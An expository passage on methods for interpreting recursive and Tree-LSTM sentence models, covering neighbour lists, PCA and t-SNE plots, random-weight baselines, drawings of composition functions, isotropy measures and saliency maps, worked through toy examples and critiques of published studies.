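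İrsoy and Cardie, in *Deep Recursive Neural Networks for Compositionality in Language*, compared neighbours across the layers of a deeper network. Their network stacks several recursive layers over the same tree, and each node passes its vector to the same node in the next layer. Only the last layer feeds the readout. They trained it on the sentiment treebank and measured distance by adding up the absolute differences between entries. In a version with three layers, the nearest neighbours of "not great" were:

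| Layer | Five nearest neighbours, closest first |
|---|---|
| 1 | as great; a great; is great; Isn't it great; be great |
| 2 | nothing good; not compelling; only good; too great; completely numbing experience |
| 3 | not very informative; not really funny; not quite satisfying; thrashy fun; fake fun |

The third layer groups "not great" with other negative phrases. A reader who saw only the first layer, whose vectors the readout never uses directly, might conclude that the network ignores negation. A neighbour list for a network with several layers should therefore name the layer, and usually include the layer that the readout uses.

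The first layer's tendency to group phrases that share a word may also have little to do with training. İrsoy and Cardie set the initial weights so that each node's vector starts as roughly the mean of its two children's vectors. Two-word phrases that share a word would then tend to be close before training. The third layer is harder to explain this way, since "thrashy fun" and "fake fun" have no words in common with "not great".

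Distances between phrase vectors are easier to interpret when the system itself uses them. In *Dynamic Pooling and Unfolding Recursive Autoencoders for Paraphrase Detection*, Socher, Huang and colleagues (2011) learn phrase vectors with recursive autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their own input. The system uses distances between these vectors to measure how similar the words and phrases of two sentences are, so a list of a phrase's nearest neighbours reflects the distances that affect its decisions.

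### Linear projection with PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. To draw a tree, one subtracts the mean of the node vectors and uses each node's positions along the first two directions as its coordinates. Lines from each node to its children help show the composition.

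Projection can shorten the distance between two nodes but never lengthen it. Nodes that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least as far apart in the full space, but nodes that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction that PCA left out.

PCA also ignores the readout when it chooses directions. Applied to the six toy phrases of one or two words, it gives:

| Phrase | First axis | Second axis | Score |
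|---|---|---|---|
| bad | −0.85 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| not good | −0.82 | −0.25 | −0.46 |
| not bad | −0.11 | +0.34 | +0.46 |
| good | −0.08 | +0.36 | +0.50 |
| very good | +0.64 | +0.27 | +0.46 |
| very bad | +1.23 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

The first axis accounts for 84% of the variation, but it has negative phrases at both ends and positive ones in the middle. The second axis accounts for only 16% but separates positive from negative perfectly. A plot of the toy network can show both axes. In a network with 150 numbers per vector, sentiment could lie mainly on the third or tenth axis and not show up in a plot of the first two, even if those account for most of the variation.

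If the readout is linear, its score can serve as the horizontal axis. Removing the readout's direction from the phrase vectors and applying PCA to what is left gives the vertical axis, which shows the largest variation among the vectors that does not affect the score.

In *Dynamic Compositionality in Recursive Neural Networks with Structure-aware Tag Representations*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2019) used PCA to plot the node vectors of the sentence "Despite the film's shortcomings, the stories are quietly moving." Their model is a Tree-LSTM whose gates also receive information about grammatical categories, such as noun or verb phrase. An ordinary LSTM first reads the words from left to right and produces the leaf vectors.

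In their plot, nodes low in the tree lie at the bottom and higher nodes lie at the top left and top right. They read this as a hierarchy very similar to that of the parse tree. The vector for the whole sentence is closer to ", the stories are quietly moving." than to "Despite the film's shortcomings", and they conclude that this vector captures the sentence's main meaning. They also present the plot as showing that the model performs well mainly because it composes meaning gradually over the tree.

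The plot can't support that last claim, because it shows only one model. Kim and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the model, such as one without the grammatical categories. If these versions produced the same layout, the layout would not explain the difference in accuracy.

### The same plot from random weights

A more basic problem with reading a hierarchy into the plot is that a recursive network computes every parent from its children, so some resemblance to the tree is likely whatever the weights are. For example, if the four words in ((a b) (c d)) lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on the first axis, and the network simply averages the two children, the phrases lie at −2 and 2 and the root at 0. The plot shows a neat hierarchy even though the network has learned nothing, because each parent sits between its children and each level spans a narrower range than the one below.

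Kim and colleagues' own model probably starts out close to this. They set all biases to zero before training, so the gates begin at values scattered around 0.5. With both forget gates and the input gate at 0.5, the equation for the memory cell becomes

```
c = 0.5 c₁ + 0.5 c₂ + 0.5 u
```

The parent's memory here is the mean of its children's memories plus half of the new content. A different network computes the leaf vectors, so they could also separate from the inner nodes' vectors without any training. Vectors may grow or shrink with height in the tree, which would spread the levels apart in a plot.

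The root's position is also weak evidence. Kim and colleagues compare the root's two children, and the root will almost always be closer to one of them. With only one sentence, that could easily be the main clause by chance. The LSTM that supplies the leaf vectors may also bias the result towards the second clause, because it has already processed the first when it reaches the second. Reversing the clauses would help to separate these explanations. If the root of "The stories are quietly moving, despite the film's shortcomings" is still closer to the main clause, and the same holds for many other sentences, clause order is not the cause.

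To find out whether a layout comes from training, one can compare the plot with plots from random weights:

1. Keep the tree, the word vectors and the size of the network. Draw new weights for the composition function from the distribution used at the start of training.
2. Do this 20 times, fit PCA separately to each network's vectors, and print a few of the plots beside the original.
3. Compute a number that measures the resemblance for each network, such as the correlation between the number of branches separating two nodes in the tree and the distance between their full vectors.
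4. Check whether the trained network's number is higher than all 20 others. If training made no difference, this would happen about once in 21 times.

Kim and colleagues do not show such a comparison. The closest published evidence comes from Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Priors*. They built a Tree-LSTM based on Kim and colleagues' implementation, left out the grammatical categories, and never trained it. They took the largest value of each entry across the network's outputs to get a sentence vector of 4,096 numbers, and trained only a simple classifier on top. They compared it with other untrained networks, including a random projection that transforms each word separately and ignores word order. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of random weights:

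| Untrained network | Sentiment (positive or negative) | Question type |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 79.3% | 88.5% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 81.3% | 89.2% |
| Tree-LSTM | 79.9% | 90.3% |

A network with random weights can produce vectors from which a classifier recovers sentiment about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues' trained model reached 91.3% on the sentiment treebank, but in a different set-up. A plot in which positive and negative sentences form two groups therefore does not prove that the network has learned to compose sentiment.

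The tree contributes little to the untrained result, since the Tree-LSTM does about as well as the random projection on most tasks. Enguehard and colleagues identify question type as the exception and suggest that the network may be using syntax there. But the Tree-LSTM leads by only 1.8 points on that task, while the projection's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the five sets of weights.

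Much of the information comes from the word vectors, which another model had already learned from large amounts of text. *Neural Language Priors* follows the method of *No Training Required* (2019), which tested random sentence encoders and also tried random word vectors. The random word vectors lowered the best sentiment accuracy by 9.3 points. A thorough comparison should therefore include one set of plots with random composition weights and the original word vectors, and another with both random. The difference between the two sets shows what the word vectors contribute.

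Some systems use random composition by design. *Tree Echo State Autoencoders with Grammars* (2020) describes a network that encodes trees as vectors and decodes them again. Its internal weights are random and fixed, and only the final layer, which chooses a grammar rule at each decoding step, is trained. Such a network could only work if random composition preserved a good deal of information about the tree. However, none of these studies compares the layout of node vectors before and after training, so it is unclear how much of Kim and colleagues' hierarchy comes from training.

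### Neighbourhood plots with t-SNE

t-SNE places vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The essay *Visualizing Representations* recommends it for word vectors for this reason. It first turns the distances from each vector xᵢ to the others into probabilities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for everything else:

```
p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (the same term summed over all k ≠ i)
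```

It then gives each phrase a point yᵢ on the plane, computes similar probabilities q from the distances between the points, and moves the points step by step to reduce

```
sum over all pairs of  pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)
```

where pᵢⱼ combines p(j|i) and p(i|j). A pair of true neighbours that end up far apart adds a lot to this sum, while a distant pair contributes very little wherever its points end up. With σ = 0.3, for example, the probabilities for "not good" in the toy network are about 98.6% for "bad", 0.9% for "not bad" and less than a billionth for "very bad". t-SNE would keep "bad" next to "not good", but has almost no information about how far away to put "very bad".

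The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and t-SNE sets each σᵢ to match it. σᵢ is smaller in crowded regions and larger in sparse ones, so the size and density of a group in the plot mean little. A common default perplexity is 30, which is too high for a single tree, since the average sentence in the treebank has 37 nodes and almost all of them would count as neighbours. The result also depends on the starting positions, so it is worth running t-SNE with several seeds and perplexities and ignoring any group that doesn't appear each time.

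Li and colleagues used t-SNE to plot words and short phrases, along with random words for comparison. "Not good" and "not nice" appear among the negative words. "Not bad" is also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Li and colleagues relate this to an asymmetry that linguists have long discussed, in which "good" is the neutral end of the scale. They conclude that the network has learned more than a fixed transformation for "not".

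The plot suggests that "not" doesn't simply reverse the sentiment. But a network that hasn't learned negation, and treats "not" as just another negative word, could produce the same plot.

The position of "not bad" could also come partly from the architecture. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that recurrent networks with small initial weights organise their states systematically before any training. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe this as a tendency to represent a sequence by its ending. An untrained recurrent network may therefore put "not bad" near "bad" because both end in "bad". "Not good" appears among the negative words despite ending in "good", so it is better evidence that the network learned something about negation in training. In a recursive network with small weights, the words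 nearest the top of a phrase's subtree would probably influence its vector most.

Two further checks would help interpret the position of "not bad". Measuring its distances to the positive and negative words in the full 60 dimensions would show whether the asymmetry exists outside the plot, and checking the classifier's prediction for the phrase would show whether the network classifies it as negative.

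A second t-SNE plot in the paper shows how whole sentences move when they gain a clause. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" moves "I like the movie" towards the negative region, but adding a positive clause to a sentence that begins with "I hate" barely moves it. Li and colleagues see this as another example of the asymmetry of negation. How far a sentence moves on a t-SNE plot is not a reliable measure of how much its vector changed, so the change in the classifier's probabilities would be a better test. In a recursive network, the added clause would have its own node vector, so the plot could show both clauses alongside the sentence they form.

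## Drawing the composition function itself

A plot of node vectors shows the results of composition for particular phrases. Drawing the composition function shows the rule that produces those results, and this rule also applies to phrases that nobody has plotted. If each vector has only two numbers, a few small plots can show the whole rule.

### Project, sum and squash

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic classifiers*, split the basic composition function into operations that can be drawn separately: projection, summation and squashing. They extended the work in Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. The drawing takes five steps:

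1. Split the weight matrix by child. In a binary network, this gives W_L and W_R.
2. Multiply the word vectors by each part and plot the results, with one colour for left children and another for right children. These points are the projections.
3. Choose a phrase and draw its projections and the bias as arrows, each starting where the last one ends. The final arrow ends at the sum.
4. Apply tanh to both coordinates and draw an arrow from the sum to the result, which is the parent's vector.
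5. Project the parents' vectors as left and as right children, and check whether they land where the words did.

For the toy network, the first four steps give:

| Phrase | Left projection | Right projection | Sum with b | After tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | (2, −2) | (1.5, −1.5) | (4.5, −0.5) | (1.00, −0.46) |
| not bad | (2, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | (1.00, 0.46) |
| very good | (−2, 2) | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.5, 3.5) | (0.46, 1.00) |
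| very bad | (−2, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 4.5) | (−0.46, 1.00) |

Addition alone could not produce the right scores here. Replacing "bad" with "good" changes the sum by (+1, −1), whichever word is on the left. Without tanh, a linear readout would therefore change the score by the same amount after "not" as after "very", but negation requires the two changes to have opposite signs. In the toy network the score would not change at all, because the two entries of the sum always add up to 4.

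The tanh makes the difference. Its curve is almost flat at 3.5 and 4.5, so an entry that large comes out close to 1 whatever the right word contributes. "Not" pushes the first entry onto the flat part and leaves the second free to vary. "Very" does the opposite:

| Replacing "bad" with "good" | Change before tanh | Change after tanh | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| after "not" | (+1, −1) | (0.00, −0.92) | −0.92 |
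| after "very" | (+1, −1) | (+0.92, 0.00) | +0.92 |

The right word's projection contains the same information twice, with opposite signs. The left word selects one copy by saturating the other, pushing it to where tanh is flat. This lets an additive function implement negation.

The fifth step shows why the toy network can repeat this and where it fails. As right children, "not bad" and "very good" both project to (1.46, −1.46), close to "good" at (1.5, −1.5), although the two phrases' own vectors are 0.76 apart. The next node can therefore treat either phrase much like the word "good". But as a left child, "very good" projects to (2.00, −2.00), the same point as "not" to two decimal places, so the toy network would negate whatever follows "very good". The projection plot shows this failure directly, while a coloured tree would reveal it only if someone drew a sentence with "very good" on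 the left.

### A network that learned arithmetic

Hupkes and colleagues tested whether training ever finds such a solution, using a task in which every phrase has an exact meaning. Their arithmetic language has words for the 21 integers from −10 to 10, the words "plus" and "minus", and brackets. A sentence is any fully bracketed expression, and its meaning is its value, so (ten minus (five plus three)) means 2.

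The tree already contains the grouping, so the recursive network doesn't read the brackets. Each inner node has three children: an operator and the number or phrase on either side of it. The weight matrix therefore splits into W_L, W_M and W_R, with W_M for the operator. Each vector has two numbers, so the composition function has only 12 weights and two biases.

Hupkes and colleagues trained their network on 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The network composed a vector for each of two expressions, and a classifier used both vectors to predict whether the first expression was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. The researchers used the classifier's error to adjust both the word vectors and the composition function, without giving the network the value of any expression. The test expressions had up to nine numbers and included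 the lengths missing from training.

Six of the eight trained networks reached an accuracy between 98% and 99%, and the other two performed at chance. Training can produce a solution that generalises to longer expressions, but it doesn't always. The drawings come from the best network, so the other five successful ones may work differently.

In that network, the vectors of the number words lay along a diagonal line in no apparent order. Their projections were well organised, with the numbers falling along one line as left children and along another, nearly perpendicular line as right children. The projections of "plus" and "minus" pointed in roughly opposite directions.

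The operator determined which coordinate became large. For "plus", the sum lay near the horizontal axis, with a first coordinate well above 1 and a second between −1 and 1. For "minus", it lay near the vertical axis. The tanh then reduced the large coordinate to about 1, so the results of additions formed a vertical line at x ≈ 1 and the results of subtractions formed a horizontal line at y ≈ 1. Hupkes and colleagues found the same two lines when they plotted 2,000 expressions with nine numbers each.

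### Why a right angle helps

A hand-set arithmetic network shows what the right angle between the two lines can achieve. Let any vector whose entries add up to 1 + 0.05n stand for the number n, and set

```
W_L = [[1, 1],      W_R = [[−1, −1],      b = (1.5, −0.5)
       [1, 1]]             [ 1,  1]]

plus projects to (1.5, −1.5), minus to (−1.5, 1.5)
```

Left children now project along the direction (1, 1) and right children along (−1, 1). When these projections are added, the first coordinate contains the difference between the two numbers and the second contains their sum. The network computes both answers every time, and the operator saturates the one it doesn't need. For 5 + 3:

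```
left child, 5       ( 1.25,  1.25)
plus                ( 1.50, −1.50)
right child, 3      (−1.15,  1.15)
bias                ( 1.50, −0.50)
sum                 ( 3.10,  0.40)
after tanh        ≈ ( 1.00,  0.38)
```

If both children projected along the same line, only one combination of the two numbers would reach the tanh, so the operator could not select between different combinations. A single line is enough for the toy network because it uses only one quantity, the sentiment of the right child.

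The result of an addition has the form (1, v) and that of a subtraction the form (v, 1). Both have the same projections in the hand-set network, because W_L and W_R use only the sum of the entries. Hupkes and colleagues found a similar pattern in the trained network, where words and phrases occupied different parts of the plane but projected onto the same two lines. They conclude that the network can in theory apply the composition function indefinitely.

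In practice, errors build up. To measure them, Hupkes and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to predict each expression's numerical answer from the vectors of the best recursive network. Its error grew smoothly with the length of the expression, and also with the depth of the tree, whether the tree branched to the left or to the right. For an expression with nine numbers that always branches to the same side, the recursive network applies the composition function eight times in a row, while a balanced tree needs only four levels. A recurrent network that read the same expressions as sequences had far more trouble with branching to the right.

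The hand-set network suggests why depth matters. The entries of its vector for 5 + 3 add up to about 1.376, which represents 7.5 instead of 8, because tanh slightly distorts the free coordinate and leaves the saturated one just short of 1. Subtracting this result from 10 gives about 2.45 instead of 2. Training can find better weights, but the network must also fit answers from −90 to 90 into a coordinate between −1 and 1. Packing the answers closely makes them harder to tell apart, while spreading them out moves more of them onto the curved part of tanh. Accuracy on the comparison task can stay high despite such errors because two randomly chosen expressions often differ by more than one or two.

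### Why larger networks need something else

Hupkes and colleagues note that the method becomes more impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 150 numbers per vector, each projection has 150 coordinates, and plotting every pair of them would take 11,175 two-dimensional plots.

PCA doesn't solve this, because tanh acts on each original coordinate separately and an axis that mixes coordinates can hide its effect. In the toy network, one such axis is the sum of the two entries, which the readout also uses. All four two-word phrases lie at exactly 4 on this axis before tanh. After tanh, the negative phrases lie at 0.54 and the positive ones at 1.46, so a plot along this axis would show one point splitting into two without showing why.

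In a Tree-LSTM, the gates also multiply the children's memories, so a chain of arrows followed by one squashing step no longer describes the computation. Sentences are also harder to analyse than arithmetic. Hupkes and colleagues knew the correct result at every node and only had to find out how the recursive network computed it, whereas with sentences both the correct result and the method are usually unknown. For their recurrent networks, they used diagnostic classifiers, simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors.

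Some of what the drawing shows can also be measured in higher dimensions. The slope 1 − p² measures how far each entry of a parent is from saturation. It is about (0.00, 0.79) for "not good" and (0.79, 0.00) for "very good". In a larger network, one can average these slopes over many phrases that begin with the same word and plot each word's averages as a row in a heat map. If "not", "never" and "didn't" saturate the same entries and other words do not, the network may be using selection by saturation. A further test is whether replacing the right-hand word changes the readout's score in opposite directions after "not" and "very".

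Hupkes and colleagues plotted a simpler statistic for a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network with two gates per cell. They drew each gate as a point whose coordinates are the fraction of the time the gate is below 0.1 and the fraction above 0.9. Some cells acted as memory for a substantial share of the time, and a few changed their behaviour as expressions got longer, but the researchers found such results hard to interpret. The same plot would work for the forget gates of a Tree-LSTM, ideally with separate points for the left and right gates and for different kinds of phrase.

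### Measuring a composition function that is too large to draw

In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used summary measures instead of drawing the weights. Their model runs two Tree-LSTMs over the same parse tree. One computes a syntactic vector of 64 numbers for each phrase, and the other a semantic vector of 1,024. At each node, the syntactic vector rescales the outputs of the semantic network's weight matrices, so the semantic composition function can differ between, for example, noun phrases and verb phrases. They trained three versions, with word vectors from GloVe, RoBERTa and Llama. Their semantic composition functions have between 3.7 and 13.5 million parameters.

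They first checked whether repeated composition damages the vectors. They took 10,000 Wikipedia sentences from outside the training data, joined the two vectors of each node and grouped the nodes by height. For each height, they plotted the smallest, average and largest vector length (norm) and the isotropy, or how evenly the vectors spread over the available dimensions. A norm that falls with height would mean that vectors shrink towards zero in deep trees, and falling isotropy would mean that they collapse into a few directions.

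They measured isotropy with IsoScore, which *IsoScore* (2021) describes as roughly the fraction of dimensions that a set of vectors uses evenly. The steps for computing it in Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, simplify to

```
IsoScore = ( (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²) − 1 ) / (d − 1)
```

where d is the number of dimensions and each λ is the variance along one PCA axis. The score is 1 if all axes have the same variance and 0 if only one axis has any. The six toy phrases plotted earlier have 84% of their variance on one axis and 16% on the other, which gives about 0.37.

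The norm rose slightly and isotropy fell slightly over the first few compositions, and then both levelled off. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that the values neither vanish nor explode in deep trees. The curves support this, but they don't show that the vectors retain information about the words. For example, all four two-word toy phrases have a norm of 1.10, whatever their sentiment.

One of the paper's tests suggests that the model does lose such information. Classifiers had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. They were right 87% of the time with averaged GloVe vectors, but only 44% with the composed vectors from the GloVe version. Accuracy fell from 63% to 41% with RoBERTa and from 56% to 25% with Llama. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher exclude this test as an outlier, partly because so many classes make overfitting likely. However, the test used the same 1,000 classes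 for the averaged vectors.

High isotropy isn't necessarily desirable either. Rudman and Eickhoff adjusted isotropy while fine-tuning three language models on nine tasks, and found that lowering it tended to improve performance.

### Does the composition function respond to syntax?

The second analysis tests whether the syntactic vector affects semantic composition. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher took all 2,162 inner nodes from 100 further sentences and added random noise to each node's syntactic vector 10,000 times. Each time, they kept the children's semantic vectors fixed and recomputed the parent's semantic vector. For every node, they measured the IsoScore of the 10,000 results and their spread, defined as the average distance from the node's normal output. The plots show the averages for each syntactic category.

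As a baseline, they computed the same measures over the normal outputs of all 2,162 nodes. In all three versions of the model, every category's spread was appreciably larger than the baseline. The IsoScore of almost every category was larger than or comparable to its baseline. They conclude that the semantic composition function is sensitive to the syntactic vector regardless of category.

The function clearly responds to the noise, but the noise is very large, with a variance of 1 in each of 64 dimensions and so a typical length of about 8. A Tree-LSTM's node vector h with 64 entries can't be longer than 8, because every entry lies between −1 and 1. Most of the altered vectors are therefore probably unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing a noun phrase's syntactic vector with that of a real verb phrase would be a more realistic test. If the test does use random noise, increasing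 it gradually would show how large it must be before the function responds.

The baseline for the spread also makes a finding of sensitivity more likely. The baseline uses distances from the average of the normal outputs, while the spread of the altered outputs uses distances from the node's normal output. If the noise moved all 10,000 outputs to nearly the same new place, the measured spread would be large even though the outputs hardly differed from one another. Measuring each set of outputs from its own average would fix this.

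IsoScore has the opposite weakness as a measure of sensitivity, because it ignores the size of the changes. If every change were a thousand times smaller, the score would be the same. Rudman and Eickhoff also show that IsoScore underestimates isotropy when there are too few vectors for the number of dimensions. The baseline uses 2,162 vectors, while each altered node uses 10,000. If the vectors came from a perfectly even normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the expected scores would be about 0.68 for the baseline and 0.91 for an altered node. The bias is much smaller for uneven distributions. If the true score were 0.1, the two estimates would differ by only about 4%.

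Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher also compared sensitivity with how often each category occurs in the training data. The correlation between frequency and IsoScore was 0.06 for the GloVe version, 0.27 for RoBERTa and 0.22 for Llama. The correlation between frequency and spread was −0.31, −0.33 and −0.18, respectively. They infer that the outputs of rare categories vary in fewer directions but move farther, so the function stays sensitive for them too. However, these correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 11% of the variation between categories.

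Even a fair measurement of sensitivity would not show that the response is useful. A more direct test would be to train a version in which the syntactic vector can't rescale anything and compare its accuracy. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher removed the three training tasks based on syntactic vectors, which lowered average accuracy on their language tests by 0.5 points with GloVe and 0.8 with RoBERTa, and raised it by 0.2 with Llama. But they point out that the syntactic network still learns through the semantic tasks, so this doesn't settle the question. All the results also depend on the parser. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher attribute the model's poor performance on two test sets, in which half the sentences were garbled, to bad parse trees.

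### Composition functions built to be readable

Another approach is to choose a composition function that is easier to read in the first place. Lewis (2019), in *Compositionality for Recursive Neural Networks*, removes the tanh and the additive part from the tensor network, which leaves

```
p_k = xᵀ T[k] y
```

where the matrices T[k] form a single tensor. Once the left child x is fixed, the parent is simply a matrix times y. One can therefore read the effect of a word on whatever follows it directly from a matrix.

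For example, let "very" be (1, 0) and "not" be (0, 1), and choose T so that the parent is ((x₁ + x₂)y₁, (x₁ − x₂)y₂). "Very" then leaves the next word's vector unchanged, and "not" reverses the sign of its second entry. "Not good" becomes (1, −0.5), which is exactly the toy vector for "bad", and a second "not" restores "good". This function doesn't saturate, and errors don't build up with depth.

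Lewis mainly aims to connect recursive networks with an approach from formal semantics in which grammar determines how the tensors of words combine. In "dragons breathe fire", two copies of T with the vector for "breathe" inserted form a tensor for the verb, which takes a subject and an object. Some words don't need learned vectors. "Who" can multiply the vectors of "dragons" and "breathe fire" entry by entry, and "himself" can copy the subject into the object's position. These operations are fixed in advance, so their role in a drawing is clear.

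The paper contains no experiments, and Lewis expects linear composition to give worse results than full recursive networks. As one remedy, Lewis proposes learning separate functions for different types of word, such as adjectives and transitive verbs.

*Banyan* (2024) simplifies the composition function in a different way. It multiplies each entry of a child by a learned weight between 0 and 1, adds the two children and then adds a bias. Each coordinate is independent of the others, so three numbers describe it completely (two weights and a bias). Because the weights are below 1, a word's influence fades predictably with its depth in the tree. With a weight of 0.7 at each step, a word five levels down keeps about 17% of its contribution.

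The price is the one that tanh avoided in the toy network. Without squashing or multiplication between the children, replacing "bad" with "good" changes the parent in the same way after every left word, so a linear readout can't register negation. The table compares the three kinds of function, using a and c for learned weights and σ for the logistic function:

| Composition function | Parameters with 2 numbers per vector | With 150 | Negation with a linear readout |
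|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: tanh(W_L x + W_R y + b) | 10 | 45,150 | Possible, through saturation |
| Lewis: xᵀ T[k] y | 8 | 3,375,000 | Possible, through multiplication |
| *Banyan*: x ⊙ σ(a) + y ⊙ σ(c) + b | 6 | 450 | Not possible |

Lewis's function is easy to read for one word at a time, but at 150 dimensions the whole tensor is far too large to inspect.

### Finding the important directions in a tensor network

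*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might reduce such a tensor to something readable. Its χ-net is an image classifier that uses multiplication instead of the usual activation functions. Each layer applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Because every layer uses its input twice, one can unfold the whole network into a tree of tensors.

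The analysis of the trained network has three steps. The first starts at the input and rewrites each layer so that it preserves vector lengths, passing any remaining scaling to the next layer. The second works back from the output and, for each connection between layers, finds the directions that contribute most to the network as a whole. The third removes the least important directions.

Dooms and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, using a three-layer network with 256 dimensions. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and the remaining structure was simple enough to draw. The first two layers were almost linear, and projecting the most important directions back onto the image produced recognisable digits.

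They also analysed each layer separately with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions of a matrix. This suggested that each of the four connections used between 83 and 229 dimensions, whereas analysing the whole network gave between 2 and 13. For recursive networks, this is a reason not to judge W_L or W_R in isolation, because a direction can look important in the matrix even if nothing higher in the tree uses it.

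χ-nets were slightly less accurate than standard networks of the same depth, although the two are equally accurate according to the abstract. With one to four layers, χ-nets reached 83.8% to 86.5% accuracy, 1.5 to 2.2 points below the standard networks. The analysis also becomes slow and memory-intensive for wide networks, because doubling the number of dimensions multiplies computing time by 16 and memory by 8.

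The tree in a χ-net has the same shape for every image, so one calculation identifies the important directions for all of them. Parse trees, however, differ from sentence to sentence, and a direction that matters in one may be irrelevant in another. *Sequence Processing with Quantum Tensor Networks* (2023) describes several tensor networks that do follow syntax and uses them to classify sequences. But *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (2025) describes current tensor networks in general as suited mainly to simpler tasks, with limited efficiency and expressive power.

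## Tracing which words and phrases drive the output

A drawing of the composition function shows how it would combine any pair of children. Explaining a single prediction is a narrower task that only requires knowing which words and phrases in the sentence the output depended on. Researchers measure this dependence using derivatives or gate values, by removing parts of the input, or by splitting the output into shares. These measures can give different results even for a phrase as short as "not good".

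### Saliency

Saliency is the size of the derivative of an output with respect to an input or node vector. For a word, this derivative is a product with one factor for every node between the word and the root. Let p₁ be the parent of the word x, p₂ the parent of p₁, and so on up to the root p_m. If r is the derivative of the score with respect to the root vector, then

```
∂s/∂x = rᵀ (D_m W_m) … (D_2 W_2) (D_1 W_1)
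```

D_k is a diagonal matrix of the slopes 1 − p_k². W_k is W_L if the path enters node k from the left and W_R if it enters from the right. Each product D_k W_k is the Jacobian of one composition step, a table showing how much each entry of the parent changes when an entry of the child changes.

To draw a saliency map of a tree:

1. Choose an output, such as the score of the predicted class.
2. Run the network from the leaves to the root, then backpropagate from the chosen output. One backward pass gives the derivative for every word and phrase.
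3. Reduce each derivative to one number, for example by adding up the absolute values of its entries.
4. Colour each node by this number.

For "not (not good)", the toy network gives:

| Word | Derivative of the score | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| outer "not" | (0, −1.62) | 1.62 |
| inner "not" | (0, 1.27) | 1.27 |
| "good" | (0.64, 0.64) | 1.27 |

Taking absolute values hides the direction of the effect. The derivative for "good" is positive here, but in "not good" it is (−0.79, −0.79), so making "good" more positive lowers the score. A map of the signed derivatives would show this reversal. A common variant multiplies each entry of the derivative by the matching entry of the word vector and sums the products. In "not good", this gives −1.57 for "not" and −1.18 for "good".

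### What depth does to saliency

Each additional node adds a factor to the product. In the toy example, the outer "not" has the highest saliency partly because it is only one step from the root. Le and Zuidema (2016), in *Quantifying the vanishing gradient and long distance dependency problem*, measured the effect of depth with an artificial task. Each sentence was a sequence of integers from 0 to 10,000, exactly one of which, the keyword, was below 1,000. The label was the keyword divided by 100 and rounded down, so 607 belonged to class 6. Each sentence came with a random binary tree. To solve the task, a network had to carry information from the keyword's leaf to the root and ignore the other leaves.

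They compared a basic recursive network with their version of the Tree-LSTM, both using 50-dimensional vectors. In sentences of 21 to 30 numbers, the basic network was very accurate when the keyword was up to three levels below the root, but its accuracy soon fell close to the 10% expected from guessing as the keyword got deeper. The Tree-LSTM stayed above 90% until the keyword was eight levels down.

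To find out whether the training signal reached the keyword, they computed

```
‖derivative of the training error at the keyword‖
─────────────────────────────────────────────────
  ‖derivative of the training error at the root‖
```

A ratio far below 1 means the signal vanishes on the way down, and one far above 1 means it explodes. For "good" in the toy network, the ratio is 0.79 in "not good" and 0.64 in "not (not good)".

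In the basic network, the ratios were very small in the first pass through the training data. They then rose steadily, but remained smaller for deeper keywords. In the Tree-LSTM, they rose sharply after two passes, sometimes exploding, and then fell and stabilised. They did not vanish even for keywords 12 or 13 levels down. Le and Zuidema suggest that the Tree-LSTM quickly finds the keyword and builds a strong link between it and the root.

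However, a network with a healthy ratio did not always use the keyword. At a depth of 10, the basic network's ratio recovered considerably with longer training, but its accuracy on these sentences stayed close to chance. Le and Zuidema attribute this to a known trade-off in recurrent networks between avoiding vanishing gradients and storing information over long distances. A saliency map can therefore show that the output responds to small changes in a word even when the network has not learned to use that word correctly.

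The shape of the tree also influences which words appear important. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) computed each word's saliency for the whole sentence vector by summing the absolute derivatives of all the vector's entries. They trained Tree-LSTMs on artificial trees as well as parse trees. In right-branching trees, which place the first words closest to the root, saliency was high in the left part of the sentence, while in left-branching trees the last words received much of it.

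Balanced trees also gave high saliency to the left part of the sentence, although all their words are at about the same depth, so depth was not the only influence. Shi and colleagues think that equal depth makes it easier for the gates to learn which words are crucial. One way to correct for depth is to divide a word's saliency by the average for words at the same depth in other sentences, so that any word that still stands out does so for another reason.

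### When saliency misses the decisive words

Li and colleagues found that a saliency map clearly failed on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." Their basic recurrent network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but the map highlighted only "the plot is interesting." The network classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive with high confidence, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie" to reach the correct answer.

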